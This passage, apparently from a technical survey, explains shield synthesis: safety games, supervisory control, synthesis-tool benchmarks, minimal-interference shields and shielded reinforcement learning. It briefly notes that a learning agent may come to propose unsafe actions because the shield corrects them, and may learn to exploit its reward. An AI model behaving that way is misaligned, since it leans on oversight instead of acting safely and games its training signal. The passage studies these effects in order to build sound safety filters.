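Könighofer and colleagues' drone example has the same structure. A drone on a grid can fly north or east and must not hit a building, but wind from the southwest may push it northeast instead. In the cell next to one building, both actions are dangerous because the wind could push the drone into the building either way. The algorithm first marks the cells from which the wind can force a collision in one step, then in two, then in three. The filter has to turn the drone away before it enters any of these cells, even though the wind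 may never blow that way. Könighofer and colleagues warn that this approach can be overly conservative because it ignores probabilities.

### Supervisory control

Supervisory control, a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, uses a very similar calculation. It models the system to be controlled, called the plant, as an automaton that generates events. A supervisor watches these events and can disable some of them, called controllable events, but not the rest, called uncontrollable events. In a factory, for example, starting a machine is controllable, but its breakdown is uncontrollable.

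Let L be the set of finite event sequences that the plant can generate, and let K be the set of those that the specification permits. Assume that K also contains every beginning of each of its sequences. K is controllable if, for every sequence s in K and every uncontrollable event u,

if su ∈ L, then su ∈ K.

A set K of permitted behaviours is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take the plant from permitted to forbidden behaviour. If K is not controllable, the designer looks for its largest controllable part, which always exists because the union of controllable sets is controllable. For finite automata, an algorithm finds this part by repeatedly removing states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden or already removed state.

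The two theories therefore solve nearly the same problem. In the water tank, the valve commands are controllable events and the changes in level are uncontrollable. Könighofer and colleagues list supervisory control among the techniques for computing shields, alongside reactive synthesis, theorem proving and model checking.

In supervisory control, the supervisor only disables events and lets the plant execute any of the others, whereas a Mealy filter replaces a bad output with a specific good one. Supervisory control also usually requires that the plant can complete its task from every state it reaches. A safety game has no such requirement, so its filter may keep a system safe in states where it can no longer do anything useful.

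### How well synthesis tools perform

Reactive synthesis is the more general problem of constructing a complete system from a specification, which may include liveness properties. For specifications in LTL, the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so solving it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. According to *Natural Synthesis* (2026), by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, the tool ltlsynt won the LTL synthesis track of SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, in 2025. It solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, and another tool, SemML, solved 1,295.

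The narrow result says little about which tool is better. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, report that new problems in the 2025 competition triggered a crash in their tool that was easy to fix. They also point out that Strix, an older tool, won the LTL tracks every year from its publication until it stopped taking part in 2023. They then ran all the tools on 1,585 problems from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem:

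| Tool | Realizability decided | Mealy machine problems solved | Circuit problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The group was evaluating its own tool, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Each tool solved the same 924 problems in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128. The differences between the tools are therefore larger than they look, because they come from only a few hundred problems.

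SemML translates the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which can also represent liveness properties. It labels each state with formulas that describe what remains to be satisfied, much like the rewriting method for LTL monitors. The complete automaton may be very large, but a winning strategy often needs only a small part of it. SemML therefore builds the automaton piece by piece and regularly checks whether the part it has built is enough to determine the winner. It uses machine learning to guide where it explores next. Poor guidance slows the search but doesn't make the result incorrect, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

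Schmitt and colleagues instead used large language models to write the system directly. Given a specification, the language model writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If it predicts that the specification is unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment. A model checker then checks the answer, and if it finds a counterexample, the language model tries again.

| Language model | First attempt | After one correction round | After two |
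|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

With two rounds of correction, GPT-5.5 solved 170 more problems than the competition winner. Its first attempts solved about as many problems as SemML 2.0 did when building Mealy machines. Neither comparison controls for the amount of computation used. Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments from the specifications, but the benchmarks are public, so the models may have encountered some of them in training. The answers are still trustworthy if the model checker is correct, because it verifies each one against the full specification.

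These tools usually return one correct system, whereas a filter has to recognise every safe output that the controller might propose. In a safety game, the winning region provides this information. A tool that stops as soon as it finds one winning strategy may miss part of the region, and a filter based on its result could block harmless outputs. Liveness adds another difficulty, because there may be no single set of permitted moves. For example, a system that must eventually issue a grant can wait one more step at any point, but it can't wait forever.

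But a filter usually enforces only a few safety rules, so its game can be much smaller than those in the competition.

### Making the Mealy machine smaller

The machine obtained by solving a game often has more states than it needs. If every state has exactly one output and one next state for each input, two states can be merged when they produce the same outputs for every future input sequence. An efficient algorithm finds the smallest machine in this case.

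Finding the smallest machine is harder when several outputs are allowed. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) note in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that the problem is then NP-complete. This applies to filters whenever a bad proposal has several safe replacements. A seemingly unimportant choice between replacements may make two states behave identically, so that they can be merged.

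Merging states in pairs isn't enough, however. Suppose that, for the same input, three states permit these outputs:

- state 1 permits 10 or 11
- state 2 permits 01 or 10
- state 3 permits 01 or 11.

Any two of the three states permit a common output, but no output is permitted by all three. Any two may therefore be able to merge, but all three cannot, and the best pair depends on the rest of the machine.

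Renkin and colleagues look for a small collection of classes, where each class is a set of states that will become a single state of the new machine. A state may belong to more than one class. The collection has to meet three conditions:

- Every original state belongs to at least one class.
- For each class and input, all the next states belong to a common class.
- For each class and input, the members of the class have at least one permitted output in common.

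They express these conditions as a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of truth values satisfies a formula. They first find a set of states in which no two can merge. The new machine needs at least one class for each of these states, so they start with that number of classes and add one at a time until the solver finds a solution. This first solution gives a machine with the fewest possible states.

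This search can take a long time, so Renkin and colleagues also provide a faster method that shrinks the machine but doesn't guarantee the minimum size. Křetínský and colleagues likewise use a SAT solver if the machine is small enough and a simpler reduction otherwise. Different outputs may lead to different next states, so they have to fix the next state for each state and input before they can minimise the machine. They leave the choice of output open for as long as possible because this can allow more states to be merged.

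Each result was scored by size, with 2 points for the smallest known solution and 1 point for one about ten times as large. SemML's Mealy machines averaged 1.92, compared with 1.70 for Strix and 1.68 for ltlsynt, although each average covers only the problems that the tool solved. Without the SAT-based reductions, SemML built circuits for 1,392 problems instead of 1,375, but the circuits' average score fell from 1.82 to 1.59.

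A filter passes on the controller's safe proposals unchanged, so minimisation can't make it intervene more often on the same sequence of emitted outputs. Minimisation can only affect which safe output replaces an unsafe proposal, and that choice may lead to a state where the controller's next proposal also needs correcting.

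## How little can a filter change, and what does that cost?

At the crossing, a filter that ignores the controller and always shows red on both roads satisfies every rule, but no car ever gets through. The rules permit this because they apply only to the emitted trace, not to the controller's proposals. They also deliberately leave out goals the controller may have, such as keeping queues short and giving pedestrians time to cross. The filter can preserve these goals only by changing the controller's outputs as little as possible, which requires a definition of what makes one change smaller than another.

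### Measuring interference

In their 2015 paper, Bloem and colleagues define minimal interference with two distances. The first, d(y, y′), compares the proposed outputs y with the emitted outputs y′. It starts at 0, stays the same at each step where the two agree, and increases at each step where they differ. The number of differing steps is one such distance, and the total number of changed signals is another. The second distance, v(x, y), measures how badly the controller's own trace violates the specification, given the inputs x. It is 0 for every trace that satisfies the specification. A shield is optimal if two conditions hold for all x and y:

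- The trace of x and y′ satisfies the specification.
- d(y, y′) ≤ v(x, y).

The filter may therefore make only small corrections when violations are small, and it changes nothing when the controller makes no errors. The all-red filter fails the second condition as soon as the controller proposes a legal green light.

Taken literally, the second condition is too strict. In the earlier example where o should equal i, a controller that sets o wrongly may still avoid a violation if the next input is favourable. On that trace v is 0, so the filter must not change anything. But if the next input is harmful, the filter has to have corrected o already. The filter must act before the next input arrives, so no filter meets both conditions. In a longer version from 2017, Bloem and colleagues avoid the problem by calling an output wrong as soon as it leaves the winning region. The shield must not change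 the controller's outputs until the first wrong one.

This determines when a filter may start to interfere. It is harder to determine how soon the filter must stop, and different kinds of shield handle this differently.

### What should the controller have proposed?

Suppose both lights at the crossing are red, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller proposes green for both roads. The 2017 paper compares two filters on this sequence:

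| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | highway green | highway green | both red |
| Filter A | both red | farm road green | both red | highway green | both red |
| Filter B | both red | both red | highway green | highway green | both red |

In step 2, filter A makes the smaller correction, changing one light while filter B changes two. But A then has to block the highway's green light in step 3, because green can't pass directly from one road to the other. Each filter changes two lights in total, but A overrides the controller twice, the second time only because of its own earlier choice. Showing green for the highway alone in step 2 would have been better than either. If the controller had then proposed green for the farm road, though, that filter would also have had to block it.

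After a wrong proposal, the filter can't determine which legal output the controller should have given, so it can't determine the state from which to check the next proposal. Bloem and colleagues solve this with a rule they call "innocent until proved guilty". The filter keeps a set of states the controller could be in if it had proposed a legal output instead.

- If the next proposal is acceptable from at least one state in the set, the filter drops the states from which it isn't and moves the rest forward.
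- If the proposal is acceptable from none of them, it counts as a new error. The new set contains every winning state that some other output could have reached, given the actual input.

This is a form of the subset construction that turns nondeterministic automata into deterministic ones. At the crossing, with H for highway green, F for farm road green and B for both red, it gives this table, where an asterisk marks an error:

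| Possible states | Both red | Only highway green, p = 0 | Only farm road green, p = 0 | Both green, p = 0 | Any green, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {H} | {B} | {H} | {H, B}* | {H, B}* | {B}* |
| {B} | {B} | {H} | {F} | {H, B, F}* | {B}* |
| {F} | {B} | {F, B}* | {F} | {F, B}* | {B}* |
| {H, B}, {F, B} or {H, B, F} | {B} | {H} | {F} | {H, B, F}* | {B}* |

If the farm road has a green light and the controller proposes green for both roads, it should have proposed either green for the farm road alone or red for both, so the set becomes {F, B}. If the controller next proposes green for the highway, that is legal from B, so the filter doesn't count a second error, whereas a filter that had kept only F would have.

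The last row is the same as the row for {B}. Any move the controller may legally make after an error is also legal after showing red on both roads. Red on both roads is therefore the correction that never requires another, and the finished shield needs only three states.

### The k-stabilizing shield

A k-stabilizing shield may override the controller for at most k consecutive steps, counting from the step where an error occurs. The shield may change any number of signals without penalty during this recovery period, but it may not change any outside it.

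The designer may already know that the controller satisfies some of the properties, for example because a model checker has verified them. Let V be the product of the automata for these properties, R the product for the properties that the controller might violate, and Q the product for all of them. The 2015 construction has five steps:

1. The violation monitor tracks the possible states of R, as at the crossing, using only states in R's winning region. It also has a recovery counter c, which starts at 0. An error sets c to k, and each step without an error lowers it by one until it reaches 0. If another error occurs while c is greater than 1, the monitor enters a fail-safe state and stays there.
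2. The validity monitor runs V and records in one bit whether the controller has broken a property that the designer took for granted. If it has, the shield may do anything from then on. This freedom can make the shield smaller.
3. The deviation monitor has two states, which record whether the shield changed the latest output.
4. The product of these monitors with Q is a safety game. The opponent picks the input and the controller's proposal, and the shield picks the emitted output, which Q reads. The shield loses if the emitted trace violates the specification, or if it changes an output outside a recovery period. Neither counts once the bit in step 2 is set.
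5. A winning strategy for this game is the shield. If there isn't one, the algorithm increases k by one and tries again, starting from k = 1.

In fail-safe mode, the shield still enforces the specification but no longer has to follow the controller, so it may show red on both roads forever. The design assumes that errors are rare. With k = 1, the counter never exceeds 1 and the shield never enters this mode.

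For a given k, the construction takes time

O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²),

where |R| and |V| are the numbers of states of R and V. Up to a constant factor, the game has k · 2^|R| · |V|² · |R| states, because the monitor may need every subset of R. Solving it takes time proportional to the number of edges, which is at most the square of the number of states. With |R| = 12 there are 4,096 subsets, and with |R| = 23 there are over eight million. The size of the controller doesn't appear in the bound.

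### Two runs with planted bugs

Bloem and colleagues tested their traffic-light shield on a controller with a timer and a car sensor on the farm road. They planted two bugs. If the last car left the farm road at a particular moment, the controller passed the green light directly to the highway. When an emergency vehicle approached, it turned only the highway light red, which is easy to miss because the farm road usually has a red light anyway. Both bugs appear in this part of the run:

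| Step | p | Possible states before the step | Controller proposes | Shield emits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | {F} | farm road green | farm road green |
| 7 | 0 | {F} | highway green | **both red** |
| 8 | 0 | {F, B} | highway green | highway green |
| 9 | 0 | {H} | highway green | highway green |
| 10 | 0 | {H} | both red | both red |
| 11 | 0 | {B} | both red | both red |
| 12 | 1 | {B} | farm road green | **both red** |
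| 13 | 0 | {B} | both red | both red |

The shield changed no other outputs in the run. In step 7, a 2-stabilizing shield could also have left the farm road's light green, but it would then have had to correct the controller again in step 8.

A second test shows an effect of filtering that the distance doesn't measure. It uses an arbiter that decides when components may use a shared bus under AMBA, a standard from the chip designer ARM. Once a locked burst of four transfers has started, no other access may start until it ends. With the planted bug, the arbiter counted a transfer before the bus was ready, so it started the next burst one step too soon. The shield blocked this start by changing one output, but the arbiter's internal state was the same as if the burst had started. For the next three steps the bus was free, but the arbiter started nothing because it was still counting down the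 blocked burst.

### When recovery can't be guaranteed

Some specifications have no k-stabilizing shield for any k. In an example from the 2015 paper, a controller with outputs o₁ and o₂ must either always keep o₁ on and o₂ off or always keep o₁ off. In the first step, the controller turns both on. If the shield corrects this to o₁ on and o₂ off, the controller may keep o₁ off from then on, which would have been legal if it had started that way. If the shield turns o₁ off instead, the controller may continue with o₁ on and o₂ off. In both cases, a single error forces the shield to override the controller at every later step.

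Trying larger and larger values of k can never show that no k works. Bloem and colleagues therefore also describe a Büchi game, in which the shield has to visit certain states infinitely often, here those where recovery is over. A winning strategy needs no memory beyond the current game state, so it ends every recovery within a fixed number of steps. If there is no winning strategy, there is no k-stabilizing shield for any k.

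Admissible shields, from the 2017 paper, also work for these specifications. Where the shield can guarantee recovery, it does so in the fewest possible steps. Where it can't, it picks the correction that allows the earliest recovery if the controller and the environment cooperate. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) calls these the adversarial and the collaborative view of the controller. In the example with o₁ and o₂, the shield picks one of the two behaviours. If the controller settles on the same one, recovery ends after one step; otherwise it never ends.

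To compute the shield, the algorithm first solves the Büchi game and fixes a winning strategy wherever there is one. It then solves the game again as if the shield could make the opponent's choices in the remaining states.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also credits admissible shields with handling errors that arrive during recovery, but the 2017 version of the k-stabilizing shield can handle these errors without a fail-safe mode too. Admissible shields can be larger. For the rule about bursts on the bus, the admissible shield has 7 latches and 271 gates, compared with 4 latches and 77 gates for the 1-stabilizing shield.

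### Errors in bursts

A brief disturbance may cause several errors in a row, which is exactly when a shield with a fail-safe mode gives up. Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016), in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, illustrate this with a specification that has two output signals and forbids turning both on when the input is 0. The controller breaks this rule in steps 3 and 4:

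| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The 2-stabilizing shield enters fail-safe mode after the second error and emits 01 from then on, even though the controller has recovered. The burst-error shield has no fail-safe mode. Its monitor computes a new set of possible states after every error, including errors during recovery, and the shield must pass the controller's output through whenever the monitor detects no error.

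Wu and colleagues measure deviation by the Hamming distance, the number of signals that differ in a step. They minimise it one step at a time, without considering which later corrections a choice might require. Tracking every sequence of errors can also take many more states. For one rule with a deadline of 12 steps, the burst-error shield has 27,338 states and took 1,415 seconds to compute, while the k-stabilizing shield has 753 states and took 6.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues report that the smaller shield also handles bursts for this rule, so the extra states were of no benefit there.

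The Hamming distance is also a poor measure if the signals encode a number. In binary, changing 7 to 8 flips four bits, but changing 7 to 15 flips only one. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) treats outputs as numbers and describes filters that can return the safe value closest to the proposed one. If a whole-number output must exceed 5 and the controller proposes 2, such a filter emits 6.

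### Writing the limits as formulas

Each of these shields came with its own algorithm. Pandya and Wakankar (2019), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, let the designer write the limit on interference as a logical formula instead. It uses two flags, one for "the controller meets the requirement" and one for "the shield has changed the output". Their tool, DCSynth, then computes a shield that satisfies both the safety requirement and the limit. They tried several limits:

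- The shield never deviates for more than k steps in a row. This is usually impossible, because the controller may make errors for longer than that.
- The shield deviates for at most k steps in a row while the controller meets the requirement. This is the k-stabilizing shield without a fail-safe mode.
- In any interval with at most e errors, the shield deviates in at most d steps. They call this an e,d-shield.

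The last two limits also forbid the shield from starting to deviate without an error.

Among the shields that satisfy the limit, DCSynth can look for one with the smallest expected Hamming distance over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. With H = 0 and no limit, this is Pandya and Wakankar's version of the burst-error shield. They tested the combinations on a requirement with two outputs and a deadline of five steps:

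| Limit | Share of steps without deviation | Longest deviation while the controller meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | unbounded |
| k-stabilizing, k = 3 | 60% | 3 steps |
| k-stabilizing, k = 1 | 71% | 1 step |
| e,d-shield, e = d = 1 | 75% | 0 steps |
| Any of these, minimised with H = 0 | 83% | 0 steps |
| Any of these, minimised with H = 10 | 86% | 0 steps |

The first row gives the figures for the all-red filter discussed earlier. The test feeds the shield random proposals, and a random pair of signals matches any fixed output a quarter of the time.

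With minimisation, every realizable limit led to the same shield, though Pandya and Wakankar note that this is not guaranteed in general. The percentages are a poor predictor of results in practice, because random proposals break the requirement far more often than a working controller would, and an average over random inputs may favour the wrong correction for real ones. The limits hold for any input, which is a reason to keep them, but the designer has to choose k, e and d by hand. The Büchi game in the 2017 paper finds the smallest k automatically.

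Other work weighs a penalty for interference against other goals. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), a simple score penalizes the shield by 1 for each action it changes, and the shield balances these penalties against its own performance objective. A shield at a road junction may therefore override a safe controller to shorten queues in unusually dense traffic. *Fairness Shields* (2024) applies a similar idea to biased decision makers. The shield must keep a measure of bias below a threshold after T decisions while minimizing the expected penalty for intervening. If the measure depends on p counters, computing the shield takes O(T^p · |X|) time, where X is the set of possible inputs.

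### Size and speed

The 2015 tool was a proof of concept in Python. Without the ban on direct switches, its traffic-light shield needs three gates and no latches, instead of 41 gates and 5 latches. The bus arbiter was a harder test:

| Arbiter rules enforced | States | Output signals | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
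| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over an hour |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | unknown | over an hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | unknown | over an hour |

The number of states alone is a poor predictor of running time. Of two specifications with 12 states, one took 0.1 seconds and the other, which has more than twice as many output signals, timed out.

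According to the 2017 paper, the three specifications that timed out have no k-stabilizing shield. Computing admissible shields for them took between 45 and 432 seconds. Wu and colleagues report a k-stabilizing shield with 101 states for rules 1, 2, 4 and 5, computed in 3,993 seconds. Both results can be right only if the two groups encoded the rules differently.

Deadlines can also make a shield much larger and slower to synthesize. One pattern requires that, after a signal q, the signal p occurs before r and within a deadline. As the deadline rose from 12 to 14 to 16 steps, the shield grew from 2,901 to 6,020 to 13,140 gates, and the synthesis time rose from 5 to 377 seconds. The simpler rule that p occurs within 256 steps needed only 134 gates. Bloem and colleagues explain that, for some properties, a single error leaves a large set of possible states to track. Without a fail-safe mode,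 the shield for the 12-step deadline has 49,840 gates.

DCSynth is much faster than the 2015 method, whereas the burst-error method is faster for some specifications and slower for others. These figures compare the number of states and the synthesis time:

| Specification | k-stabilizing | Burst-error | DCSynth, H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 7 states, 0.1 s | 7 states, 0.2 s | 4 states, 0.008 s |
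| Arbiter rules 1, 2, 4, 5 | 101 states, 3,993 s | 253 states, 473 s | 12 states, 1.3 s |
| Pattern with deadline 12 | 753 states, 6.3 s | 27,338 states, 1,415 s | 14 states, 0.009 s |
| Largest arbiter specification | 3,278 states, 2,274 s | 7,859 states, 2,272 s | 588 states, 6.0 s |

Pandya and Wakankar took the first two columns from Wu and colleagues without knowing what hardware had produced the times, so they call the comparison of times only indicative. Hardware can't explain the difference in size, though. The DCSynth shields in the table have exactly as many states as the specifications. This is probably because, with no limit on interference, a shield only has to track which state its own output has reached, and not what the controller should have done. Much of the older shields' size therefore comes from the stronger guarantee that they hand back control after an error, and only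 part of the improvement is due to a better tool.

Recent work also reduces the memory and computation that shields for physical systems need. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) compresses a finished shield to fit on an embedded device. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield enforcing a limit of order n on speed, acceleration or jerk has to store exactly n past states, where speed has order 1 and acceleration order 2. Their synthesis method also skips large regions already identified as unsafe.

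### Small corrections that break something else

Minimal interference makes the controller's other good properties likely to survive, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The 2017 paper gives an example with an arbiter that grants two resources, each infinitely often. A safety rule requires that, in a certain state, a request leads to exactly one grant. The arbiter breaks this rule by granting both resources at every request, and it grants neither in between. The shield has to remove one of the two grants each time. If it always removes the grant of resource 1, every correction changes a single signal and every recovery takes one step, but nobody receives resource 1 again.

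The shield can prevent this if the designer writes down the liveness properties to preserve. Bloem and colleagues add a second condition to the game: if the controller's own outputs satisfy these properties, the shield's outputs must too. The shield then has to keep granting each of the two resources, for example by alternating between them. Building such a shield requires solving a harder kind of game, called a Streett game, and the shield protects only the listed properties.

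## What happens when a filter surrounds a system that learns?

Unlike the controllers in the earlier examples, which may contain bugs but don't change while they run, an agent that learns by trial and error does. It proposes many unsafe actions because it has to try actions to find out what they do, and it adapts to whatever follows, including the filter's corrections. The safety guarantee still holds, since a filter built from a winning region works for any sequence of proposals, but the filter affects what the agent learns and how fast.

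### Before or after the agent's choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, an initial state, a set A of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward function R. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows neither P nor R. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

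Alshiekh and colleagues, whose water tank example illustrated the safety game, place the shield before or after the agent chooses an action. In both cases, the shield tracks the game state g and reads a label l, which a labelling function computes from the environment's state.

In pre-shielding, the shield emits the set of all safe actions:

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

The agent picks an action a from this set, and the shield moves to δ(g, l, a). If an agent were learning to run the road crossing, for example, the shield would offer it "both red" and "highway green" after a step in which the highway was green. After a step with both lights red, it would add "farm road green". If an emergency vehicle were approaching, it would offer only "both red".

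In post-shielding, the agent proposes an action first, and the shield is the Mealy filter from the safety game, with the label as its input x and the proposed action as y. A pre-shield is not quite a Mealy machine, because it has to emit its output before the agent chooses, while its next state depends on the choice. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use an extended machine that takes both the label and the action as input. Its output function reads only the label, while its transition function reads both. The machine is like a Mealy machine with respect to the label and a Moore machine with respect to the action. A post-shield couldn't work this way because, unlike a pre-shield, it has to be able to copy the proposed action to its output.

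The learning algorithm determines which placement is easier. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding simple and lets the agent make the final decision. A pre-shield can be hard to integrate with an algorithm that has no masked version. A post-shield can surround any agent, even one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

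A post-shield chooses replacement actions without regard to the agent's goals. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this interference by letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. If the list contains all actions, the shield always executes the safe action that the agent ranked highest. Some algorithms already rank actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q-learning because it makes the best permitted action easy to identify.

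### Which action gets the reward?

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)),

where α sets the size of the update and the maximum is over all actions b.

With a pre-shield, the agent only has to restrict this maximum to the actions the shield permits in s′, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Otherwise it may overrate s′ because of an action it can never take there.

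A post-shield creates a harder problem. Suppose the highway has a green light and the agent proposes green for the farm road. The shield shows red on both roads, and the agent receives a reward that reflects the queues. The agent can use this reward to update its estimate for "both red", the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the estimate for the proposed action, "farm road green":

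- The agent gives the proposal a negative reward, so it learns to avoid it without ever having carried it out.
- The agent credits the proposal with the reward that the substitute earned. The two actions then end up with similar estimates, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one.

The shield must stay on after training in either case. Under the second rule, an optimal policy may propose unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Without the shield, the lights at the crossing would then switch directly from one green to the other. Punishment makes unsafe proposals less likely but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them. For example, the agent may never have tried a particular unsafe action in a particular state, and so never been punished for it.

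Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives similar advice for the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values. The experiments by Krasowski and colleagues only partly support this advice. They compared four ways of recording a correction:

| Method | Update for the proposed action | Update for the executed action |
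|---|---|---|
| Naive | reward received | none |
| Penalty | reward received, minus a penalty | none |
| Safe action | none | reward received |
| Both | reward received, minus a penalty | reward received |

The experiments trained agents to stabilise a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five algorithm variants with ten random seeds each. On average, the penalty method produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or the closest safe one. Updating the executed action helped when the filter chose the closest safe action but hurt when it chose a random one.

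A likely reason is that a random replacement may be an action that the agent would hardly ever choose. On-policy algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy, and such replacements violate this assumption. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn from actions that something else chose. The recommendation to update the executed action is therefore safer for off-policy algorithms than for learning algorithms in general. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that other tasks may need a carefully tuned penalty, and that the penalty may fail altogether if the agent learns to exploit the reward.

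### Does learning still converge?

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any Markov decision process, under certain conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues extend this result to shielded learning by treating the shield as part of the environment. Each state of the combined process is a pair (s, g), where s is the environment's state and g is the shield's state. With a pre-shield, the combined process omits the unsafe actions and otherwise keeps the original transitions. With a post-shield, it keeps all the actions, but an unsafe action has the same effect as the action the shield substitutes for it. Both are Markov decision processes, so the same algorithms converge to an optimal policy on them under the same conditions.

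The argument depends on several conditions:

- The unshielded environment must itself be a Markov decision process.
- The shield must not change over time. A post-shield may choose its replacements at random, but the probabilities must stay constant for each combination of environment state, shield state and proposal.
- The agent must observe g as well as s.

The last condition isn't met if the agent at the crossing observes the queues and any emergency vehicle, but not the current lights. When it proposes green for the farm road, the shield passes the proposal if both lights were red in the previous step and shows red if the highway was green. The agent can't distinguish these cases, so the same action in what looks like the same state has different effects depending on the past. For this agent, the environment is no longer a Markov decision process, and the argument fails.

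Alshiekh and colleagues also claim that a post-shielded agent need not know about its shield. This is true for safety, but convergence generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state. They identify an exception when the specification only restricts each step separately and the latest label determines the state of the environment model. The shield then needs no memory, so observing s is enough. Otherwise the agent has to learn on a larger state space, because the shield's states combine those of the specification with those of the environment model.

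The second condition rules out shields that improve with experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one that changes continuously as the agent collects data. The agent then has to explore beyond the actions currently permitted, which creates a trade-off between exploration and safety. The argument also doesn't add any guarantees to an algorithm that lacked them before. Q-learning with a table converges if it tries every action in every state often enough, but there is no general proof that Q-learning with a deep neural network converges.

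Convergence alone doesn't ensure a good policy, because the shield may have removed the best safe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't do this. A perfect filter passes every safe action and replaces every other action with a safe one, where an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the winning region. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

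A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. Any policy combined with the filter executes only safe actions, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best return achievable with the filter therefore equals the best return a safe policy can achieve without it.

The theorem requires the same filter during training and deployment, and it doesn't bound how long learning takes. A shield computed on a coarse environment model may block actions that are safe in reality, so the agent can learn only the best policy that the shield permits. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that even with a perfect filter, an agent without safety constraints may earn more reward.

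### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks. Every shield with a reported synthesis time took two seconds or less to compute.

| Task | Learning algorithm | What the shield prevents | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Q-learning with a table | crashes, and more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | faster learning, no violations |
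| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | crashes into walls or the opponent | faster learning, no violations |
| Car driving around a block | deep Q-network | crashes into walls | faster learning, no crashes |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | deep Q-network | running out of oxygen, and surfacing too early | same score, no violations |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related method | overflow, running dry, and switching the valve too soon | same final policy, reached much sooner |

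On the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a rule. Alshiekh and colleagues varied how many actions the agent ranked and whether it received a penalty when an unsafe proposal was corrected. On the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. The others settled on longer paths.

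Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite about penalties. In principle, a penalty for corrections shouldn't exclude any good behaviour, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the replacement itself. The penalties on the grid therefore probably disrupted learning rather than changing which path was best. Neither result shows how penalties would affect learning in other tasks.

The ranked list also speeds up learning because one step can update several estimates. If all three ranked actions are unsafe, the agent can update those three and the one the shield executed. Part of the improvement on the grids may therefore come from these extra updates rather than from avoiding danger. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues tried an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions, but it never reached the maximum reward.

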